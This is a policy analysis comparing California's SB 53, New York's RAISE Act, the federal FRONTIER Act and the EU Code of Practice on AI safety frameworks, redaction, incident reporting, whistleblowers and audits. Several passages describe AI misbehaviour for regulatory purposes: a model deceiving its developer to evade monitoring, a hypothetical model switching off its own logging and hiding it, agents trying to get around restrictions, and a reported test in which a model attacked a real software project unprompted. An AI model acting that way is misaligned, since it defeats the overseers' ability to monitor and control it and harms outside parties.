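New York's wording is slightly stricter. The final RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A New York court would have more reason to reject a framework that states only that the company takes biological risk seriously.

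In both states the transparency report is due before or at release, and a company may include it in a system card, the technical document that most labs already publish with a model. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must summarise their risk assessments. The July FRONTIER Act requires assessment results from every frontier developer, but only for assessments made under a framework, which developers in the lowest tier do not have to write.

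The federal bill also lets a developer delay publication if it releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer must send the report to the Commerce Department immediately and publish it when the model is released more widely. This provision would suit a restricted release like that of Anthropic's Mythos.

The EU's Code of Practice gives regulators more information than California does, but may give the public less. Signatories send the European AI Office their full framework and a full report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies that build on a model can also ask for documentation of its capabilities and limits, which the developer normally has 14 days to supply.

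| Document | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, final | FRONTIER Act, July version | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; yearly review | Public; yearly review | Public within a year of enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large if that is later; yearly review | Full text to the AI Office within five business days of completion; public summary if needed |
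| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release, in machine-readable form | Full text to the AI Office by release; public summary if needed |
| Risks from internal use | To the state every three months | To the state every three months | To the Commerce Department every three months | No separate periodic filing |
| Outside checks | No audit; the model report describes evaluators' involvement | Same as SB 53 | Public summary and redacted report within 30 days | Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the model report |
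| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold |

Registration reveals little about risk. New York and the federal bill require contact details and the names of major owners, including anyone with 5% or more of a private company. The public list of registered developers is more useful because it shows outsiders which companies accept that the law covers them. New York's regulator must maintain this list under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026).

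### Why publish, and why not?

A duty to follow a framework is much easier to enforce when the framework is public. California's legislature had another reason to require publication. In findings that AGORA reproduces, it acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Publication also helps developers learn from each other, since a company that reads about a rival's failed safeguard can check its own model for the same weakness.

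Supporters also hope that customers, insurers and investors will compare developers and favour the safer ones. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argue that standard AI disclosures could build trust and speed adoption, much as financial reporting rules helped securities markets grow. However, companies' revenue figures are roughly comparable because accountants follow common rules, whereas their scores for biological risk may come from entirely different tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the regulator publish every framework in one catalogue, which would make them easier to find but not much easier to compare.

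Some of the industry is comfortable with public disclosure. TechNet, which opposed SB 1047, supports federal transparency rules that foster public trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Other companies object to particular demands, and the Washington Examiner reported complaints about the data-sharing requirements in the June federal draft. From a detailed report, rivals can learn which training methods work, thieves can learn how a company protects its weights, and attackers can learn which tricks got past the safeguards.

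These are good reasons to withhold methods but much weaker reasons to withhold conclusions. Disclosing that a model crossed a danger threshold shows attackers which model is worth attacking, but it reveals far less than describing how testers got the model to help.

Lawyers may also end up writing the reports. A company liable for false statements has a reason to publish claims that nobody could prove false, such as that it uses "a range of rigorous evaluations". Drafters of the rules can make it harder to be vague by requiring specific facts, such as the number of people in a trial, the result and the threshold the company set beforehand.

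### How redaction can empty a report

Suppose a developer's report on a biological test contains the five statements below. All the grounds in the middle column appear in the July FRONTIER Act.

| Original statement | Ground for removing it | Is the ground convincing? |
|---|---|---|
| Most novices failed at the third step of a named laboratory procedure | Public safety | Yes, since it shows an attacker where help is needed |
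| 47 of 135 novices succeeded with the model, and 27 of 135 without it | Trade secret | No |
| The threshold for withholding the model was an increase of ten percentage points | Risk-prevention mechanism | No |
| The filter stopped 970 of 1,000 attacks, and the rest used a named technique | Cybersecurity | For the technique, but not for the count |
| The head of biosecurity advised against release | Trade secret | No |

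The model raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points, so under its own threshold the developer should not have released it. If the developer removes all five statements, the public will learn only that it tested for biological risk, applied safeguards and decided to release the model, all of which would be true.

California and New York allow redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to this list, a phrase that could cover almost everything in a document about preventing risk. It also omits the word "necessary" for frameworks, transparency reports and compliance audits, but permits redactions to IVO reports only as far as they are "reasonably necessary". Applying the "reasonably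 necessary" limit throughout the bill would be an easy improvement.

All three texts require the developer to describe the character of each redaction and justify it. In California and New York, this duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer can withhold part of the explanation too. A stronger rule would also list facts that developers may not redact, such as the threshold, whether the model crossed it and what the company then decided. Disclosing those facts would have exposed the developer in the example.

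Officials can spot an abusive redaction much more easily if they have the original. New York's first version of the RAISE Act gave the attorney general access to the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final act's redaction clause doesn't grant that access. Like California's, it only requires the developer to keep the redacted information for five years. This preserves evidence for an investigation, but officials may never learn that one is needed.

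The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the under secretary of commerce an unredacted copy of anything they redact. But other clauses, inconsistently, give that official only a redacted version of compliance audit reports. The bill limits access to incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff with a "specific need to know", but does not apply this limit to the unredacted copies. Congress should extend the limit to those copies, since an office that holds every leading lab's security details would be an obvious target for spies.

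Someone also needs the power to reverse a bad redaction. Under the July bill, federal and participating state officials could ask the under secretary to review a redaction, with a decision due within 30 days. But this review covers only IVO reports, and the bill does not require the developer to republish the report if the under secretary rules against it. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636*, a bill to amend the RAISE Act, would have an outside verifier check whether a developer's redactions comply with the law. This should add little cost if the verifier is already reading the originals.

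### Models in internal use

The state laws require a transparency report when a company makes a model available to a third party, but not when it only uses the model internally. Critics have called internal deployment a blind spot in many earlier proposals, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The issue became more urgent after the hacks by OpenAI's agents, which partly involved a secret unreleased model.

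An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a provision on publishing assessments of internal use, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025). The enacted law instead requires large developers to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The default schedule is every three months, but developers may choose another reasonable one. New York and the federal bill require the regulator to agree to any other schedule.

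The state laws require a summary of "any assessment" of internal risks, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send. The developer must still describe in its framework how it assesses such risks, and must follow that framework, but the framework could provide for very few assessments. The federal bill would require a summary of "an assessment" every three months, which more clearly implies that one must exist.

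A developer can meet the filing deadline and still leave officials uninformed for months. If it starts using a model for research on 1 February and files its summary at the end of April, it will have used the model for three months before any official reads about it. Amodei's proposal to require an assessment whenever internal use begins would shorten this delay, provided the developer had to file the assessment immediately.

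The case for confidentiality is stronger for unreleased models than for released ones, because spies would learn from a public summary which model to steal. California exempts the filings from its public records law. New York tried to do the same, but its exemption refers to section 1421 of the act, while the filing duty is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are open to public records requests, though the state's general exemption for trade secrets would probably protect much of their content.

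Secrecy can also extend to the government's own rules. Fortune reported criticism of the Trump administration for sharing the framework of its model-testing scheme only with companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Confidential test results can be compatible with public oversight, but keeping the rules secret is hard to defend.

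### How much of the research does AI do?

The newest demand is for developers to disclose how much of the work of building new AI systems they have automated with AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks AI's ability to do this work is the capability most likely to make AI development outpace any fixed schedule for updating safety standards. Its August blueprint would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports, with metrics an examiner could audit and a description of how people oversee the automated work. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days. The government would publish combined figures annually and could order an accredited verifier to investigate a particular company.

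The group followed this in October with a framework that would give the US government more information about AI's role in developing new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

A regulator that asked only how much of a developer's code AI writes would miss a large drop in human review. Suppose AI systems write 80% of the developer's code changes in one quarter, and people review every change. In the next quarter AI writes 85%, but people review only half of those changes. The share written by AI has risen by five percentage points, while AI-written changes that no one reviewed have gone from zero to 42.5% of the total. The unreviewed share is also easy to distort if an engineer who approves 500 changes a day counts as having reviewed them all.

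The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill from Reps. George Whitesides (D-California) and Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina), focuses on work completed without human review. Federal evaluators could request a developer's internal metrics, including its estimates of such work and the methods behind them, according to Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. CAISI would track the trend, and federal tests before release would cover a model's ability to do AI research on its own.

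The bill relies on testing agreements between the government and developers, which are currently voluntary, so a developer that declined to sign one would apparently not have to disclose anything. The quarterly filings in the August blueprint would be compulsory, which makes them a better source for a regulator trying to track all frontier developers.

Developers reasonably worry that disclosure would help their rivals. How fast a lab automates its own research may be one of its most valuable secrets, and publishing only combined figures gives limited protection when a law covers just a handful of companies. If a report gave the average for four developers, each could subtract its own figure and work out the average for the other three. The government could publish ranges or trends instead. If Congress limits automated research, the government will need the detailed figures to check whether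 companies comply.

### False and misleading statements

California bars any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. New York copied both rules, which cover interviews and blog posts as well as formal reports.

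Both states exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so a sincere but unreasonable statement is not protected. Suppose a company announces in June, based on a careful trial, that its model gives novices no significant help with pathogens, and a better trial in September finds that the model does give significant help. The exemption protects the June statement, but not the same statement repeated in October by people who have seen the new results.

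New York's act penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk only when a large developer makes them. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the act provides no enforcement against smaller frontier developers for such statements.

The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower in most respects, because it applies only to transparency reports and only to developers that "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression. A chief executive who falsely told a conference that the company had run every promised test would not breach it. The bill's good-faith exception adds little, since a developer can hardly convey in good faith something it knows to be false. Extending the ban to public statements about the framework would bring it closer to the state laws.

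The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already act against companies that deceive their customers, but it has much less power over those that stay silent. In September 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed a bill under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

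A House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would also direct the FTC to decide which information developers must give to the agency and which to the public, according to Capitol Releases. The information would include a summary of training data and whether the developer collects user data, so the bill would help consumers and artists more than people worried about catastrophes. It creates no new penalties and treats a violation as a breach of existing FTC law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told Bloomberg Government that companies might welcome a federal standard but distrust the agency's rulemaking while critics accuse it of politicisation.

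### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. A company could argue that requiring a safety framework forces it to state opinions as well as facts, because the company must say, in terms the government has chosen, which AI capabilities it thinks could cause a catastrophe, a subject on which experts disagree.

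Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California support part of this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law requiring online businesses to assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

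Defenders of disclosure rely on an older line of cases that began with *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertising. These cases give governments more freedom to require disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The *NetChoice* decision also helps them, because the court suggested that a duty to measure and disclose some kinds of risk might be acceptable. It objected because this law concerned children's exposure to speech the state disfavoured, which is quite different from the risk that a model will help someone release a pathogen.

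This reply is convincing for release dates, test results and whether a company followed its procedures. It is less certain for a framework's predictions about future dangers, although the developer chooses its own thresholds and the state does not dictate its conclusions. The objection is strongest for harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code covers and the August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would add to US law. To report on that risk, a company may have to decide which political messages count as manipulation, which is close to what the court rejected in *X Corp.* Drafters who want to cover manipulation should put it in a separate clause that a court could strike down without affecting the duties on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

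## Which incidents must be reported, and who may speak up?

A transparency report mostly describes what a developer expects of its model, while an incident report describes for regulators what went wrong. Incident reports are most useful if they arrive before anyone has been badly hurt, but some of the laws require them only afterwards.

### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

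- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

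Of the four kinds of incident on California's list, only the fourth covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. New York's final RAISE Act uses almost the same list. The July FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, keeps the four kinds but does not require death or injury for the first and third. If thieves copied a model's weights in March and did nothing with them until September, the federal bill would require a report in March, when officials might still prevent an attack. California would require one only after the theft had led to an injury.

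The EU's rules define serious incidents by their outcomes, which include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A single suicide linked to a chatbot could qualify. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights.

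Two American proposals would require earlier warnings. In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A developer might therefore have to report a dangerous capability before the model has used it. Lori Trahan outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act in a release that Targeted News Service dates to 19 November. Her revision covers near misses, deception of the developer, and incidents that the company should have known about. The July text already covered some deception, so the larger changes are the addition of near misses and of incidents the company should have known about.

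### When the clock starts

| Text | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, final | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Under secretary of commerce for AI security |
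| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Discovery | Commerce Department |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

The third column matters as much as the second. Suppose a monitoring system alerts a developer on 1 March that a model in internal use may have switched off its own logging. On 5 March engineers find good evidence that the model did so deliberately and hid the fact, and on 20 March an outside investigator confirms this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have a reasonable belief on 5 March and have to report by 8 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would make the report due on 4 April. That is 27 days later, 12 because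 of the longer deadline and 15 because of the later start.

A California State Assembly analysis describes the reporting deadline as 15 days from the incident, but under the enacted law, the 15 days start when the incident is discovered.

A discovery rule also favours companies that investigate slowly. A reasonable-belief rule is better, but a company that never reads its alerts will not learn the facts that trigger the deadline. A rule covering incidents the developer should have known about would solve this problem. In the example, the report would be due on 4 March if competent staff would have recognised the problem from the first alert. Developers can fairly object that one alert among thousands looks obvious only in hindsight, so the test should be what a careful developer would have noticed at the time.

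The July bill is least clear about emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours after it "discovers" the incident. The ordinary duty, to tell the under secretary responsible for AI security within 72 hours, needs only a reasonable belief, so the emergency duty could start later. The ordinary duty also applies "except as provided" in the emergency clause. Read literally, this could mean that developers must report the worst incidents only to law enforcement and not to the under secretary. The sponsors probably meant the developer to tell both, and the bill should require it.

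A report written in three days will often be incomplete or wrong. California requires it to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. The EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Congress could copy the EU's follow-up requirements, since a short deadline is easier to accept when the first report can be brief and a proper account must follow.

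### The July 2026 test

During a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that no harm resulted.

SB 53 was in force, but it almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody stole weights, died or was injured. The deception clause does not apply either, because it covers deception of the developer, and the people deceived here were outsiders. The same would be true under New York's act once it takes effect in January.

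Under the July FRONTIER Act, whether Anthropic would have had to report the incident depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. A regulator could argue that a model is out of control once it attacks a real project that nobody told it to attack. Anthropic could reply that the testers had deliberately switched off the model's cyber safeguards and could have stopped the test at any time. The regulator has the better argument, because the ability to stop a model is of little use until someone notices what it is doing. On that reading, Anthropic would have had 72 hours to report, starting when it learned enough to believe that control had been lost. The near-miss clause in Trahan's revision would make a report more likely, depending on how the final text defines a near miss.

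Anthropic has signed the EU Code, but a harmless event probably does not qualify as a serious incident. If the European AI Office treated the event as a serious cybersecurity breach, Anthropic would have had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

None of these texts puts a duty on the institute, which was best placed to see the event first. Members of the public can send reports to California's emergency office, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar channel, though the under secretary would only have to review reports from developers. If an outside tester took three weeks to tell the developer, the 72 hours might not start until then. Requiring testers to notify the developer promptly would fix this with little added burden.

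In response to autonomous hacks by AI models during testing, House Democrats have signalled investigations and new rules, while Republicans complain that federal agencies are not enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). The Republican complaint is reasonable as far as punishment goes, since hacking is already a crime, but criminal law doesn't generally require a company to tell the government what its model did.

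### Too many reports or too few?

Companies worry that broad definitions would leave regulators with too many trivial reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million internal tasks a day, and its monitors flag one in 100,000 as a possible attempt to get around a restriction. That one company would generate 100 alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. If each needed a separate report within 72 hours, officials would have little time for the few that mattered. Moran's bill tries to avoid this by having the Commerce Department consult developers and other experts on the reporting thresholds.

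Civil society groups have the opposite worry, that only disasters will count as reportable incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a California developer does not have to report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office. A company could find that its model gives novices serious help with a pathogen and have no incident to report until someone used that help.

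Grading the duty by severity would solve both worries. A developer could report within 72 hours when a model defeats a safeguard or reaches an outside system, and send a quarterly count of the attempts its controls stopped. Regulators should read those counts carefully, because a company that monitors closely will find more near misses than one that barely monitors.

Companies also worry about blame, which California addresses by keeping incident reports secret. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, though legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's emergency office will start publishing a summary report in 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress and the president would receive anonymised totals each year from 2028. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report, but it also makes it hard for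 outsiders to tell whether anyone acted on the reports.

Aviation regulators give people a better incentive to report near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents. An AI law could similarly waive penalties for developers that promptly report events that caused no harm, while still penalising those that hide them.

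### A warning from cybersecurity

Congress has tried fast incident reporting before. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies 72 hours to report an attack once they reasonably believe it has occurred. But Congress left the federal cybersecurity agency to define which incidents and companies the law covers, and the duty does not begin until the agency's final rule takes effect. In 2024 the agency proposed a rule, which it estimated would cover more than 300,000 organisations, and industry groups objected that it was too broad. Four years after Congress passed the law, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

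Moran's bill has the same weakness, because it lets the Commerce Department decide which models are covered and what the reporting thresholds are. The July FRONTIER Act is safer in this respect because it defines an incident in the statute and gives the under secretary 180 days to set up the reporting channel. Its undefined term "loss of control" could still cause years of argument, as could "near miss" in the revision. Congress could put working definitions of both terms in the statute, to apply until the regulator refines them.

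### Whom does whistleblower law protect?

Regulators also need to hear from people inside the companies, because a developer that decides an event is not an incident will not report it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

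SB 53 partly solves that problem. It protects employees who report a reasonable belief that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter.

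However, the protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who runs the training computers and notices that the company has skipped a promised biological test is probably not covered. "Illusion" is too strong a word, because California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for telling the state about a breach of SB 53. The main gap is that such an engineer has no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

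The Institute for Law & AI notes that outside evaluators are also unprotected. A developer could respond to an unwelcome report by ending the evaluator's contract or access. Protection matters because outsiders may be the first to see a model misbehave, as the July test shows.

Whether a whistleblower is protected also depends on what the warning is about. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave. Whoever is right, SB 53 would probably not have protected a warning about child safety, because harm to individual children falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

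New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects whistleblowers more broadly than SB 53 in some ways. The labour law covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

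The June draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have turned state rules against retaliation into a national standard, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Section 113 would have protected people across the AI industry and stopped employers from making them waive those rights. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this protection had no expiry date, whereas the sections on developers' duties and outside assessments would have lapsed after three years.

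The July FRONTIER Act dropped the section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An employee could report a critical safety incident through the public channel, but that channel is not designed for reporting a skipped test or a false statement. The bill also would not stop the company from firing the employee afterwards.

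Congress could fill the gap by passing a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460). Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, introduced it with Ted Lieu in 2025, which may explain why the July text left the subject out. The bill's text on congress.wiki gives workers a right to a jury trial and takes its burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. A worker only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. That rule would help in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal.

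H.R. 3460 will also lapse in January. If the next frontier bill still lacks whistleblower protection, its sponsors could add the text of H.R. 3460 and extend it to outside evaluators.

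## Who should check what developers say?

A whistleblower can expose a skipped test, but a regulator that relies on whistleblowers will miss problems that nobody reports. Frontier AI laws and bills use four kinds of routine check: the developer's own statement, a compliance audit of whether the developer followed its framework, an adequacy assessment of whether that framework reduces risk enough, and testing by government staff.

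### One company, four checks

Suppose a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that raises novices' success rate at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous biological procedure by at least 40 percentage points. The company runs a careful trial in which 20% of novices succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it. The increase is only 15 points, so the company releases the model.

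The company can truthfully state that it tested the model and stayed within its threshold. A compliance auditor would read the trial records, confirm that nobody moved the threshold after seeing the results, and pass the company. An adequacy assessor would probably fail it, because a 40-point threshold would let the company release a model that nearly tripled novices' success rate. Government testers would run their own trial. If they were better at drawing out the model's abilities, they might find an increase of 30 points where the company found 15.

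| Check | Result for this company | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | "We followed our framework" | What the company has committed itself to in public | Whether the statement is true |
| Compliance audit | Pass | Whether the company kept its promises | Whether the promises were good enough |
| Adequacy assessment | Fail | Whether the plan reduces risk enough | Dangers outside the assessor's methods or access |
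| Government testing | An increase of 30 points | What this version of the model can do | How the company behaves between tests |

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two outside checks, for compliance and for adequacy, to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question, but judging the argument takes work. King is right that adequacy is much harder to judge, but his comparison makes a compliance audit sound easier than it is, because the auditor has to find out what staff did as well as what they wrote down.

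Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped devise the IVO model, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Hadfield describes independent verification as a crash test of the product. That description fits government testing better than it fits the July FRONTIER Act, under which IVOs would mainly assess a company's framework, governance and safeguards.

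### How the audit clause came and went

California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in early 2025, also required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Legislators dropped that clause before passing the bill in June, and the amendments Governor Hochul later negotiated did not restore it.

In the same month, the experts Newsom had commissioned after the veto recommended outside evaluation, and in July Senator Wiener added an audit clause to SB 53. The audits would have started only in 2030 and checked compliance, not adequacy. Even so, lawmakers had removed the clause by September, when they also raised the bill's revenue threshold. The pressure to remove it probably came from the state chamber of commerce and the technology trade associations that opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended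 it, although legislators were bargaining over several provisions at once. The enacted law requires developers only to disclose outside evaluators' involvement, and a developer can truthfully report that there was none.

Illinois then made audits compulsory in SB 315, by which time some of the largest developers were asking for them. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed annual audits and named the Illinois bill as part of the foundation for a federal law. A big developer gives up fairly little by agreeing to a compliance audit, since even the company in the example would pass every year.

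### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives uses both kinds of outside check. Every large developer would hire a compliance auditor each year. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The word "substantially" gives the auditor some latitude, so a company that skipped one of twenty promised tests might pass, even if that test was the biological trial. The auditor would still have to describe the omission if it was material.

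Very large developers would also hire a licensed IVO to make adequacy assessments. To get a licence, an applicant would have to submit its proposed tests and methods, list its staff's qualifications and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary of commerce for AI security could consult panels of experts before granting or revoking a licence.

The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer can't negotiate changes before the government sees the findings. The compliance audit lacks this protection, because the auditor's report goes to the developer, which then sends the government a redacted copy.

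If an IVO delivered a critical report on 1 March, the next steps would be:

- By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommended corrections.
- Within seven days of receiving that response, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether it is adequate.
- By 31 March, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the original report.

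The IVO would have to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, for example because a model had gained a new ability. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, so that the secretary could consider an emergency order.

Anthropic's leaked October draft also has a 72-hour rule, but the 72 hours would start only after evaluators complete their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report. An evaluator who found an imminent danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore wait about seven weeks before the 72 hours started. The FRONTIER Act's version is better because the 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion.

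The FRONTIER Act also bans IVOs from knowingly making material misstatements or omissions in their reports. The bill's verification section sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, so the main penalty for a dishonest IVO would be losing its licence. The bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. This immunity would cover an IVO that carelessly missed an obvious flaw. Few firms would take the work without some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them, but a cap on damages for negligence would keep firms in the market and still give them a financial reason to be careful.

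The bill would let the weak framework in the example stay in place for some time. If the company had earned $4 billion over the past three years, it would count as large but not very large, so it would need only a compliance audit. No one outside the company would have to judge its 40-point threshold unless the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks covered it.

The adequacy assessments would also start late. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence at the end of December 2027, existing very large developers would have until the end of December 2028 to hire an IVO. If no IVO got a licence, this duty would never begin.

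### Government testers

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues write that these evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public release, whereas the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on IVOs. In a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, describes its purpose as bringing in "an outside set of eyes". In the example, government evaluators could have found the 30-point increase before anyone outside the company had the model.

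Evaluators who work in a company every day would learn things that are missing from its reports. They might also start to see problems the way the company's staff do. American bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis critics accused some of these examiners of deferring to the banks they supervised. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce that risk, but they would know each company's systems less well.

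A Senate bill from 2025 would have given the job of checking developers' claims to the Energy Department. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a programme of standardised and classified testing that the department would have had to set up within 90 days. The department runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has scientists with security clearances and classified computers. But in the review of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan points out that using such resources on AI models requires clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

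For now, the main federal tester is CAISI, which works through voluntary agreements. The first two, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provide for access to major new models before and after release. In 2025, working under its agreement with OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But companies have their own interest in fixing flaws that endanger customers, so a finding that a company should not release a model at all would be a much harder test of a voluntary agreement.

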